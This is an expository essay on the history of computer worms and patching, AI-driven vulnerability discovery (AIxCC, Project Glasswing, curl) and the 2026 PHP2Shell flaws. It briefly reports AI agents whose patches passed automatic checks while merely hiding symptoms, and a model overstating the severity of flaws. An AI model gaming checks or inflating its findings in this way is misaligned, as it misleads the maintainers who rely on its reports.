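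Designing a bomb was much easier. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design one using only public information, and within about three years they had a credible design. Governments could not have controlled everyone who could learn the physics, but they could watch a fairly small number of mines, reactors and enrichment plants.

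Gas centrifuges have since made this harder, because they use much less electricity than the early enrichment plants and are easier to hide. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But buyers still needed thousands of precise parts, which someone had to make and ship. In October 2003 American and allied officials seized a cargo of them on its way to Libya, and two months later Libya agreed to give up its weapons programme.

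## Computer worms and software patching, 1988 to 2025

Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to make, but attacks on computers need no scarce material. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, often without anyone opening a file. Its author needs little more than a computer and knowledge of a software flaw. A patch for the flaw is just as easy to copy, but it has to reach every vulnerable machine. Unlike a faulty boiler, an attacker can study each new defence and look for a way round it.

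### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that attacked computers running Berkeley Unix, an operating system common in universities. It got in by exploiting flaws in network programs and guessing weak passwords. Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm is?* (2024) reports that the worm infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet within 24 hours, though the count was a rough estimate. The worm destroyed no files, but it kept reinfecting the same machines until they were too slow to use. Many administrators disconnected their computers to protect them, which also cut them off from emailed instructions for removing the worm.

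Twelve days later, an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the head of a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University agreed to set up a permanent response team there. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team on 6 December. The team, later the CERT Coordination Center, gave people a place to report flaws and administrators a trusted source of warnings, but it could not make anyone install a fix.

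### Ten minutes in January 2003

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's SQL Server, a database program. A buffer is memory that a program sets aside for incoming data. If the program doesn't check the length of a message, one that is too long for the buffer overwrites neighbouring memory. An attacker can write the excess so that the computer runs it as instructions.

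The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data. An earlier worm, Code Red, had to contact each address and wait for a reply before it could send itself. Slammer needed no reply, so each infected machine sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed.

Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimate that each copy of Slammer initially tried about 4,000 addresses a second on average. At least 75,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so about one try in 57,000 succeeded, and each copy found a victim roughly every 14 seconds. Since every victim immediately started searching too, the number of infected machines should have doubled about every ten seconds. The measured doubling time was 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine becomes 75,000 in less than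 two and a half minutes. Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes, would have needed about ten hours.

Slammer soon slowed because it clogged the networks it was spreading through, but it still infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses. The true number was higher, because a bug in the worm's random number generator hid some copies from their monitors.

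Within an hour, many network operators were blocking Slammer's packets. This relieved the congestion but protected almost no one from infection, because the worm had already reached nearly all the vulnerable computers. Slammer's traffic led to cancelled flights, put some Bank of America cash machines out of action and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle, even though the worm had no instructions to steal or delete anything.

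Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, on 24 July 2002, in *Microsoft Security Bulletin MS02-039*. The disclosure had gone well, because the researcher who found the flaw kept it private until the patch was ready. But administrators had to install the patch by hand, and many people did not know they were running the vulnerable software, because other products included a version of it.

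The six-month gap between patch and worm later shrank. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in mid-July, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003).

### How Microsoft responded

Microsoft began changing its policy before Slammer. After Code Red and another worm, Nimda, struck its products in 2001, Bill Gates sent all staff a memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. Gates told them to put security ahead of new features and to deliver fixes to customers automatically. The memo could not fix the software that customers were already running, and Microsoft took years to apply it to its products.

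**Regular and automatic updates** shorten the time during which attackers can use a known flaw, though they do not stop zero-day attacks. In 2003 Microsoft began releasing patches on a fixed day each month, which let companies plan when to test and install them. Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed. Rescorla's argument against looking for flaws rests partly on this problem. Automatic installation reduces this problem. Microsoft planned to turn automatic updates on by default in Service Pack 2, an August 2004 update to Windows XP. eWeek reported that this would have been illegal in some countries, so the update instead made users choose "on" or "off".

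A firewall blocks unsolicited network traffic. Windows XP already had one that would have stopped Blaster, according to eWeek's *Windows XP SP2*, but Microsoft had left it off by default and few users noticed it. Service Pack 2 turned on a better one, so a worm like Blaster could not reach the flawed program from outside, even if the user had never installed the patch. The firewall did not help once a user had opened a malicious attachment.

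**Memory protections** make flaws harder to exploit. Service Pack 2 added Data Execution Prevention, which marks areas of memory as holding only data. The processor will not then run code that an attacker has planted there through a buffer overflow (Redmond magazine, *Security Watch*, 2004). Attackers adapted by stringing together fragments of the program's own code, which the processor would still run. Microsoft responded by loading programs at unpredictable addresses, so attackers would not know where the fragments were. This especially hinders worms, which have to work on thousands of machines with nobody there to correct a wrong guess.

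**Coordinated disclosure and bug bounties** reduce the chance that attackers learn of a flaw before a patch exists. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it only after the maintainers have had time to fix it. A bounty gives the finder a reason to report the flaw instead of selling it to an attacker. In a review published in 2022, Microsoft counted more than 70,000 reports from outsiders over 20 years, which led it to publish about 7,600 flaws. It had paid more than $40 million in bounties since 2011.

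### Fewer worms

In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore and colleagues expected fast worms to become a standard weapon. They argued that a worm as fast as Slammer could also exploit less common programs, infecting a population of only 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour. They called for automatic defences, since no administrator could react in time.

Worms as fast as Slammer did not become common. Code Red, Nimda, Slammer, Blaster and Sasser all caused major outbreaks between 2001 and 2004. Only a few outbreaks in the next 13 years were on a similar scale, including Conficker in 2008 and WannaCry in 2017. This list is weak evidence because it depends on which outbreaks made the news, but it fits the judgement of specialists. Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing*, a review ten years after the Gates memo, found experts inside and outside the company who thought Windows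 had become much harder to break into.

The timing suggests that Service Pack 2 helped, but other things changed too. Home routers, which also block unrequested traffic, became common, and criminals who wanted to make money from infected computers had good reason to avoid attention. Worms also spread to devices other than PCs. In 2016 the Mirai worm took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying factory-set passwords. James Forshaw, a security researcher who contributed to Microsoft's review, thought exploitable bugs had become harder to find over 20 years, but that there were also more places to look for them.

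### Removing a whole class of flaw

Most of Microsoft's measures are based on the assumption that programs will keep containing buffer overflows. A more ambitious approach is to stop programmers from creating them. Languages such as C and C++ rely on the programmer to keep data within its limits in memory. Memory-safe languages such as Rust enforce those limits, partly by rejecting dangerous code before it runs and partly by checking the program as it runs.

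Google began moving new work on Android, its phone operating system, to memory-safe languages around 2019. In 2019, memory-safety flaws made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities. By 2024 the share had fallen to 24 percent (Google, 2024), and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 it fell below 20 percent for the first time.

The share of memory-safety flaws can fall simply because other flaws become more common, so the absolute numbers matter more. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, and Google projected 36 for 2024. The shares and counts imply that other flaws rose from about 70 to about 115, while the total number of flaws roughly halved.

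Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. Flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix those in old code. If the average flaw lasts 2.5 years, as Google assumes for its own software, the share left after t years is e^(−t/2.5), so five-year-old code has about a seventh as many flaws per line as new code. (With the slower decay found in a study of open-source software, it has a bit less than a third as many.) Once new code stops adding memory-safety flaws, the total falls as people fix the old ones. This solves the problem of a defender who finds 15 flaws a year in a program that gains 20, at least for this class of flaw.

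Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in five million lines, which Google caught before release, and people have had less time to search the newer code. Even if the true Rust rate were 100 times higher, it would be about one-fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

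Rust also saved work. Google's programmers had to undo medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++, and spent about 25 percent less time reviewing Rust code. Most security measures add cost or inconvenience, which slows their adoption, so the saved work may matter as much as the added safety. However, phones that no longer receive updates do not get the safer code.

### WannaCry

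On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It was also ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. In March, Microsoft had patched the flaw that the worm used.

The worm badly affected the National Health Service (NHS) in England, which was not a specific target. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and infected 595 GP practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. That evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the worm's code, which stopped it from locking more machines.

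Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so old software was only a small part of the problem. Trusts could have protected these devices by installing the March patch. The NHS's technology body had sent alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April, but nobody had a formal way to check whether trusts had acted on them. The same body had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack and failed every one, but it could not order them to improve.

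### Defensive success or displacement

WannaCry was unusual among ransomware attacks because it spread as a worm. Ransomware gangs more often break into one organisation at a time, using a stolen password, a deceptive email or an unpatched server. Firewalls and memory protections do little against someone who logs in with a valid password. Like Peltzman's argument about safer cars, this raises the question of how much of a defence's benefit people cancel by changing their behaviour.

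Some criminals probably switched to ransomware as worms became harder to write, since they have good reason to use whatever still works. But ransomware would probably have grown anyway, because it is profitable and cryptocurrency made the payments easier to collect. Worms can also deliver ransomware to many victims at once, so if they were still as easy to write as in 2003, gangs would probably have released many more like WannaCry. They mostly haven't, which suggests that the defences against worms worked, although some gangs may prefer to choose victims who can pay.

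WannaCry also infected a much smaller proportion of computers than the Morris worm did. The Morris worm hit about one in ten of the computers on the internet in 1988, while WannaCry hit fewer than one in 5,000 of the more than a billion personal computers in use in 2017. But by then hospitals depended on computers for scans, test results and patient records, so each infection could do more harm, and total damage could rise even as the infection rate fell.

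Loss data cannot show whether total damage per computer has risen or fallen. Five months after WannaCry, the NHS had not calculated what the attack cost. The government later estimated about £92 million, but the NHS had not recorded how many GP appointments it cancelled. Police totals include only reported crimes, and they mix break-ins with frauds that involve no software flaw. Spending is also hard to interpret, since a large security budget could mean that defence is expensive or just that there is more to protect. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that estimates of what an offensive operation costs vary by six orders of magnitude. He finds that scholars lean towards the view that offence has had the advantage in cyberspace, but have reached no consensus.

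Better data exist on how attackers get in, and they show that the move away from software flaws did not last. The American telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual study of data breaches. In the 2026 edition, which covers November 2024 to October 2025, software flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren't Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that flaws accounted for 31 percent of cases and stolen passwords for 13 percent. These are shares, so they don't show whether either kind of attack became more or less frequent. Passwords also remain useful to attackers who are already inside.

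Verizon's researchers attribute the change more to slow patching than to attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

### Getting patches installed

Slammer, Blaster and WannaCry all exploited flaws that Microsoft had already patched, but users often had understandable reasons for delaying installation. A patch can break other programs. In CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), the US government urged people to install the update but told them to back up their data first. Some NHS scanners had Windows XP built in, and only the manufacturers could update them. The owner of an unpatched machine also bears only part of the harm. Computers infected with Slammer, for example, clogged networks that other people were using. Few software users faced the financial pressure that made boiler insurers insist on repairs.

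Urgency speeds up patching. By the evening of 14 May 2017, two days after WannaCry struck, 44 percent of GP practices in England had the necessary patches. But organisations cannot treat every flaw as an emergency, and the number of serious flaws is growing. Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws that the US government lists as already under attack. CyberScoop reports that they fully fixed only 26 percent of these in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and that the median time to complete a fix rose from 32 days to 43. At that pace, most organisations would still have been vulnerable to Blaster, which arrived less than a month after the patch that would have stopped it.

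## AI that finds software flaws, and the work of fixing them

Most organisations were slow to install patches even before AI made software flaws much easier to find. AI agents have now found thousands of flaws in widely used programs, and the people who maintain those programs, many of them volunteers, are struggling to keep up.

### How an AI agent audits code

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can search files, run programs and act on the results. Designs differ, but an agent that audits code usually works through five steps:

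1. It reads the code, looking for places where data from outside enters the program.
2. It proposes a flaw, such as a buffer overflow like the one that Slammer exploited.
3. It tests the idea by writing an input that should trigger the flaw and running the program on it. If nothing goes wrong, the agent revises the idea or drops it.
4. It reports the flaw, with an estimate of how serious it is and instructions for reproducing it.
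5. It drafts a patch, rebuilds the program, and checks that the input no longer does any harm and that the program still passes its usual tests.

The test in step 3 is important because a language model can describe a convincing flaw that does not exist. Many systems also use fuzzing, an older technique that runs a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzing rarely produces inputs with a complicated structure, such as a valid PDF file with a particular form inside it, but a language model can often write such an input after reading the code that handles it.

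### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA and a US health research agency ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, and Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how it worked. For about 143 hours, the teams' systems searched versions of real open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them based on past flaws but written afresh so that a model could not reproduce a known answer. A patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw only up to two, because a repair helps maintainers more than a report of a flaw does.

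Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. In the final, they also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

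DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, such as a proof, a patch or a verdict on someone else's report, so this is not the cost of fixing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. That total excludes the engineers' pay. A single good system would probably cost less per flaw, since the seven teams often solved the same ones.

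Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs under ideal conditions to see how much the language models had contributed. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. The teams found 22 that it missed, and for 15 of these the organisers had told the systems which part of the code had recently changed. Team Atlanta won with almost 80 percent more points than the runner-up, largely because its system kept working after its two closest rivals had stopped.

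### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their own software. Anthropic had not released the model to the public because it lacked strong enough safeguards against misuse. It also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results of these scans up to 22 May:

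| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws of every severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical candidates that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Real flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported high or critical flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

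The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it often overstated its severity. The 530 reports include some that nobody had checked, because a few maintainers asked for the model's findings directly. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

Only 14 percent of the reported flaws had patches. Anthropic gave three reasons. Many reports were recent, and maintainers have 90 days under Anthropic's policy before the company publishes a flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some patches. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

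Companies that controlled their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two releases before. Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that used a less capable model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code, whereas an open-source fix usually has to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. But Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws these customers found but didn't fix, so their repair rate is unknown.

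The security expert Bruce Schneier was sceptical of the whole account. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them, but this also meant that outsiders could not check most of its claims. On the comparison with other models, Simecek and colleagues' test showed that inexpensive models can recognise many real flaws when given the relevant files, which is easier than searching a whole program.

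### The dispute over the numbers

By 2 November, the number of candidate flaws listed on Anthropic's public dashboard had grown to 37,966 (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 percent of those as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, 3,225 of them without an outside review, and knew of 629 patches.

A week later the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had made only 7,349 of its 37,966 findings public, and just 217 were fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared these figures with Anthropic's dashboard and found that they were accurate but that VulnCheck had misread some of them. (VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, as Cornelißen points out, and Cornelißen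 runs a small scanning service.)

The figure of 217 covers entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. The dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. The trend depends heavily on which figure is used. VulnCheck counted only 15 new fixes between early September and early November, while the dashboard's total rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from the 421 that VulnCheck had quoted in September.

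The ledger has 7,349 entries, but many give the public no useful information about the finding. Before Anthropic notifies a maintainer, an entry shows only a date and a hash, a short code computed from the details of the finding. If Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they have not changed. The ledger therefore partly addresses Schneier's complaint, but only for findings whose details Anthropic has released.

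Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. However, VulnCheck also took the roughly 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. It had better evidence of this in September, when it identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

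The 94.2 percent figure covers only the one-sixth of candidates that outside firms had reviewed, and it includes real flaws that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix. None of these figures covers what Glasswing's partners found and fixed in their own products, so they cannot show whether the project as a whole has succeeded.

VulnCheck's main criticism still holds after these corrections. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 1,596 reported flaws of all severities and 97 patches. By November, the share with patches had doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of flaws without a known patch had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Recent reports explain only part of this backlog. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of those early reports would still have had no known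 patch more than five months later. In the extended version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defensive phase requires defenders to fix more than half of what they find.

The danger from the unfixed flaws is harder to judge. VulnCheck knew of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and attackers had used only two of them. Most of the flaws may be of little use to attackers, or private reporting may have given maintainers time to fix the useful ones first.

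### The view from curl

The program curl, which transfers data over the internet, runs in phones, cars and games consoles. Its maintainers have described a flood of AI-assisted reports. In May, a scan with Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the security team spent hours on them and found only one real vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others were false positives about documented behaviour, and one was an ordinary bug.

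The main problem, however, was the volume of credible reports. Later that month Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and that their quality was "way higher than ever before" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A bad report is quick to reject, but a detailed and credible one takes hours to investigate, even if the flaw turns out to be trivial.

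In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August so that its team could rest. Holders of paid support contracts were exempt, according to LinuxBot's *Stenberg*, which reposts a notice from the news site LWN.net. Stenberg recalls in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that several other open-source projects also took time off.

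The break did not end the overload. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where volunteers can help assess and fix them. More than 90 percent of recent submissions had turned out to be below high severity. Stenberg accepts that public reporting gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws, but sees no way to avoid it.

In October Anthropic also launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends a project the model's findings without human review. Professional testers assessed 97 early findings that the scanner had rated high or critical and found only one invalid, according to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings. A representative of OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, told Pogorelec that early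 AI reports had been "appalling" but that Anthropic's were now as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

The results at curl were very different. In Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed only five of 45 findings as vulnerabilities. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last was completely wrong, and the fix it proposed would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about. (VulnCheck reports that curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, with nine still undecided.)

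Part of the difference probably comes from the sample, since the testers looked only at findings with high ratings. Curl's maintainers also apply a stricter standard. They increasingly refuse to call something a vulnerability if it depends on a combination of options that no real application would use.

Yet the same scanner found what Stenberg calls one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time. In rare conditions, it let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The report arrived on 15 September with a complete demonstration. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. A maintainer who ignored AI reports because most concern trivial problems would have missed this flaw.

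### Why fixing became the limit

Finding software flaws now depends mostly on computing power, and anyone with the money can run more AI agents. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best models' score on one test of finding known vulnerabilities rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. The rest of the work, including fixing the flaws, still depends on people.

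The first bottleneck is triage, deciding whether a report is real and how urgent it is. An agent can show that an input crashes a program, but a crash is a security problem only if an attacker could supply that input, which depends on how people use the software. By October Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. The OSS Scanner service speeds up reporting by moving this review to the maintainers, so Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends it only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

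Fixing a flaw requires knowledge of the particular program. A maintainer has to find the underlying mistake, look for similar ones nearby, write a test and avoid breaking software that relies on the existing behaviour. Few people know a given program well enough to do this, and training more of them takes longer than a few weeks.

Installation is the last bottleneck. The dashboard's 629 patches are fixes that maintainers have released, whether or not users have installed them. Verizon's figures suggest that installing them could often take more than a month.

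### Whether AI and money can relieve it

AI can write patches quickly, but they are not always correct. In the AI Cyber Challenge final, the systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents each of the 63 planted flaws, along with an input that triggered it. The agents produced 110 patches that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers judged 38 percent of one agent's patches and 46 percent of the other's to be wrong.

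Some of these patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent might just limit the number of repetitions. Another patch stopped an image program from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Reviewing all 110 patches took two person-weeks, or about 11 per working day, so they saved time on writing fixes but still needed a good deal of expert attention.

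About 84 percent of Team Atlanta's patches in the final were correct, as were 79 percent of the runner-up's, but two other teams each got fewer than a third right. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several inputs that trigger the flaw, fuzz the repaired program or ask a model to criticise the fix. The simpler agents used a model from February 2025, so they would probably do better with a current one.

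The fixes made by Claude Security's customers are the best evidence that AI can speed up repair on a large scale, though SecurityWeek reports that a person still has to approve each one. These customers also had the authority to change the code and staff who knew it, so their success could be due as much to paid maintainers as to AI-written patches.

Open-source projects have also begun to receive funding. In August Anthropic created a fund with $35 million in credits for open-source security. TNW (2026) reports that the fund's grants will pay for patching live vulnerabilities, automating the work so that other projects can copy it, and designs that remove whole classes of flaw. The credits pay for the use of Anthropic's models and not directly for volunteers' time, so they will help most where AI can do the triage and repair.

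DARPA tried paying the people who find flaws to take more responsibility for fixing them. After the final, it offered its seven finalist teams up to $200,000 each to find and fix flaws in important software, and tracked how they worked with maintainers. The teams had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Checking reports more carefully before sending them may also help. Cornelißen says that his service has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, all verified and sent with a reproducible demonstration, and that maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. That is eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's average of seven and a half, so his much higher repair rate is not due to sending fewer reports per project. But the projects he reported to may have been less busy than ones like curl, which receive reports from many sources at once.

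None of these measures gets patches onto users' machines any faster, and AI makes it easier for both researchers and attackers to learn about flaws from published fixes. Stenberg has noticed that as soon as curl announces a set of fixes, researchers use AI to search them for omissions and to look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code.

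## AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2026

Attackers can use many of the same AI tools as the researchers who report flaws. The best-documented contest between them in 2026 was over PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a vulnerable server without logging in. Researchers using AI worked out how dangerous the flaws were, and PHP's developers prepared patches in secret, but word leaked just before the patches were ready.

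### PHP2Shell from 2024 to November 2026

Most of the dates below come from *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | An outside audit leads PHP's developers to the first signs of one of the flaws |
| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an AI-assisted audit |
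| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report that attackers could use the flaw to run code |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October | Details begin to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC |
| 21 October | PHP releases patches at 14:00 UTC, a day earlier than planned |
| 26 October | A security firm reports attacks using Node2Shell, a separate flaw |
| 28 October | A news report describes break-ins through PHP2Shell |
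| 19 November | PHP's patches for seven more critical flaws make the news |

The 2024 audit came close to finding the problem. Auditor Mihail Kirov recalls in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that he reported two faults in the relevant code, one of them only as a crash. A PHP developer fixing one of the audit's findings then noticed the deeper weakness, but nobody could show how an attacker would use it.

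The security team drew up several possible fixes, but each would have broken existing programs, given attackers a new way to knock servers offline, or forced many outside developers to change their own code. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation later called the delay "a structural failure".

AI helped end this delay by making a working attack much cheaper to develop. Calif's audit was part of an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that OpenAI otherwise restricts, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026). Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw on the same day. Less than two weeks later, the security firm Wiz reported another way to attack it.

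Rescorla's case against reporting flaws depended on different people rarely finding the same one. Here several teams found the same flaw at almost the same time, so leaving it unreported would probably not have kept attackers from finding it for long. But the teams' similar tools may partly explain the timing, and attackers with weaker models might have needed longer.

The repair took about ten weeks. The flaws were in parts of PHP that handle nearly every request, and the developers still had to solve the problems that had stopped them in 2024. The foundation also wanted the largest hosting companies to have the patches before the public did, but this plan failed two days before the intended release.

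Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies spread after the firm deleted it (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). A forum user also admitted to breaking the embargo without knowing there was one (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). The foundation could not release the patches immediately because its developers were still packaging them.

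Early on 21 October the software company Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance, released it to its own customers. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports are not credible. The foundation's checks support Barnes, since it had tested several of the supposed exploits circulating the previous evening and found none that worked. The foundation also objected that anyone could now study the fix to locate the flaw, while every other PHP user was still waiting for a patch.

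The leak also helped some defenders. The security company CrowdSec used the leaked details to write a filter that blocked suspicious requests, and released it almost four hours before PHP's own patches. But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how many administrators first had to find out whether they ran PHP at all. Slammer's victims had the same difficulty identifying affected systems in 2003.

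Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. Japanese banks were among them, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Disconnecting a server protects it immediately, but for a bank's customers the result is much the same as an attack that takes the website down.

### What the attackers achieved

Reports of the damage conflict largely because people used "exploitation" to mean attempts, break-ins or losses. An attempt is a request intended to use the flaw, and a break-in is an attempt that works. A loss is the harm that follows, such as stolen data or a hospital's cancelled appointments. The number of attempts is a poor measure of losses, because a million attempts can all fail and a single break-in can lead to large losses.

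Attempts clearly began before the patches. Amazon recorded one on 17 October, three days before the public leak. In *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), the security firm OffSeq reports that its decoy servers received their first suspicious request about 16 hours before the release. CrowdSec had blocked 17 internet addresses before PHP published the official records of the flaws. Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (2026) suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently. Independent discovery would weaken OpenAI's claim, reported in Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did.

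The number of attempts rose quickly after the release. The internet company Cloudflare had counted millions by 22 October. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports 10,073 blocked attempts from 1,187 addresses over five days. The two counts are compatible because the companies watch different networks.

CrowdSec's figures also suggest that most of these attempts were not serious. The known methods require several requests to the same server, but half of the addresses sent just one request in total, and only 24 sent ten or more to a single CrowdSec sensor. The largest wave came from machines that had mostly attacked an earlier flaw, React2Shell, and someone apparently redirected them to the new one within a morning.

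Evidence of break-ins is much thinner:

- On 22 October, Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reported that analysts were seeing "large-scale evidence of exploitation". On the same day, German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that no attempt had yet worked.
- The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the report. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, quotes its corrected account of a "small number of failed exploitation attempts".
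- By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.
- On 28 October, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network connected with the US government.

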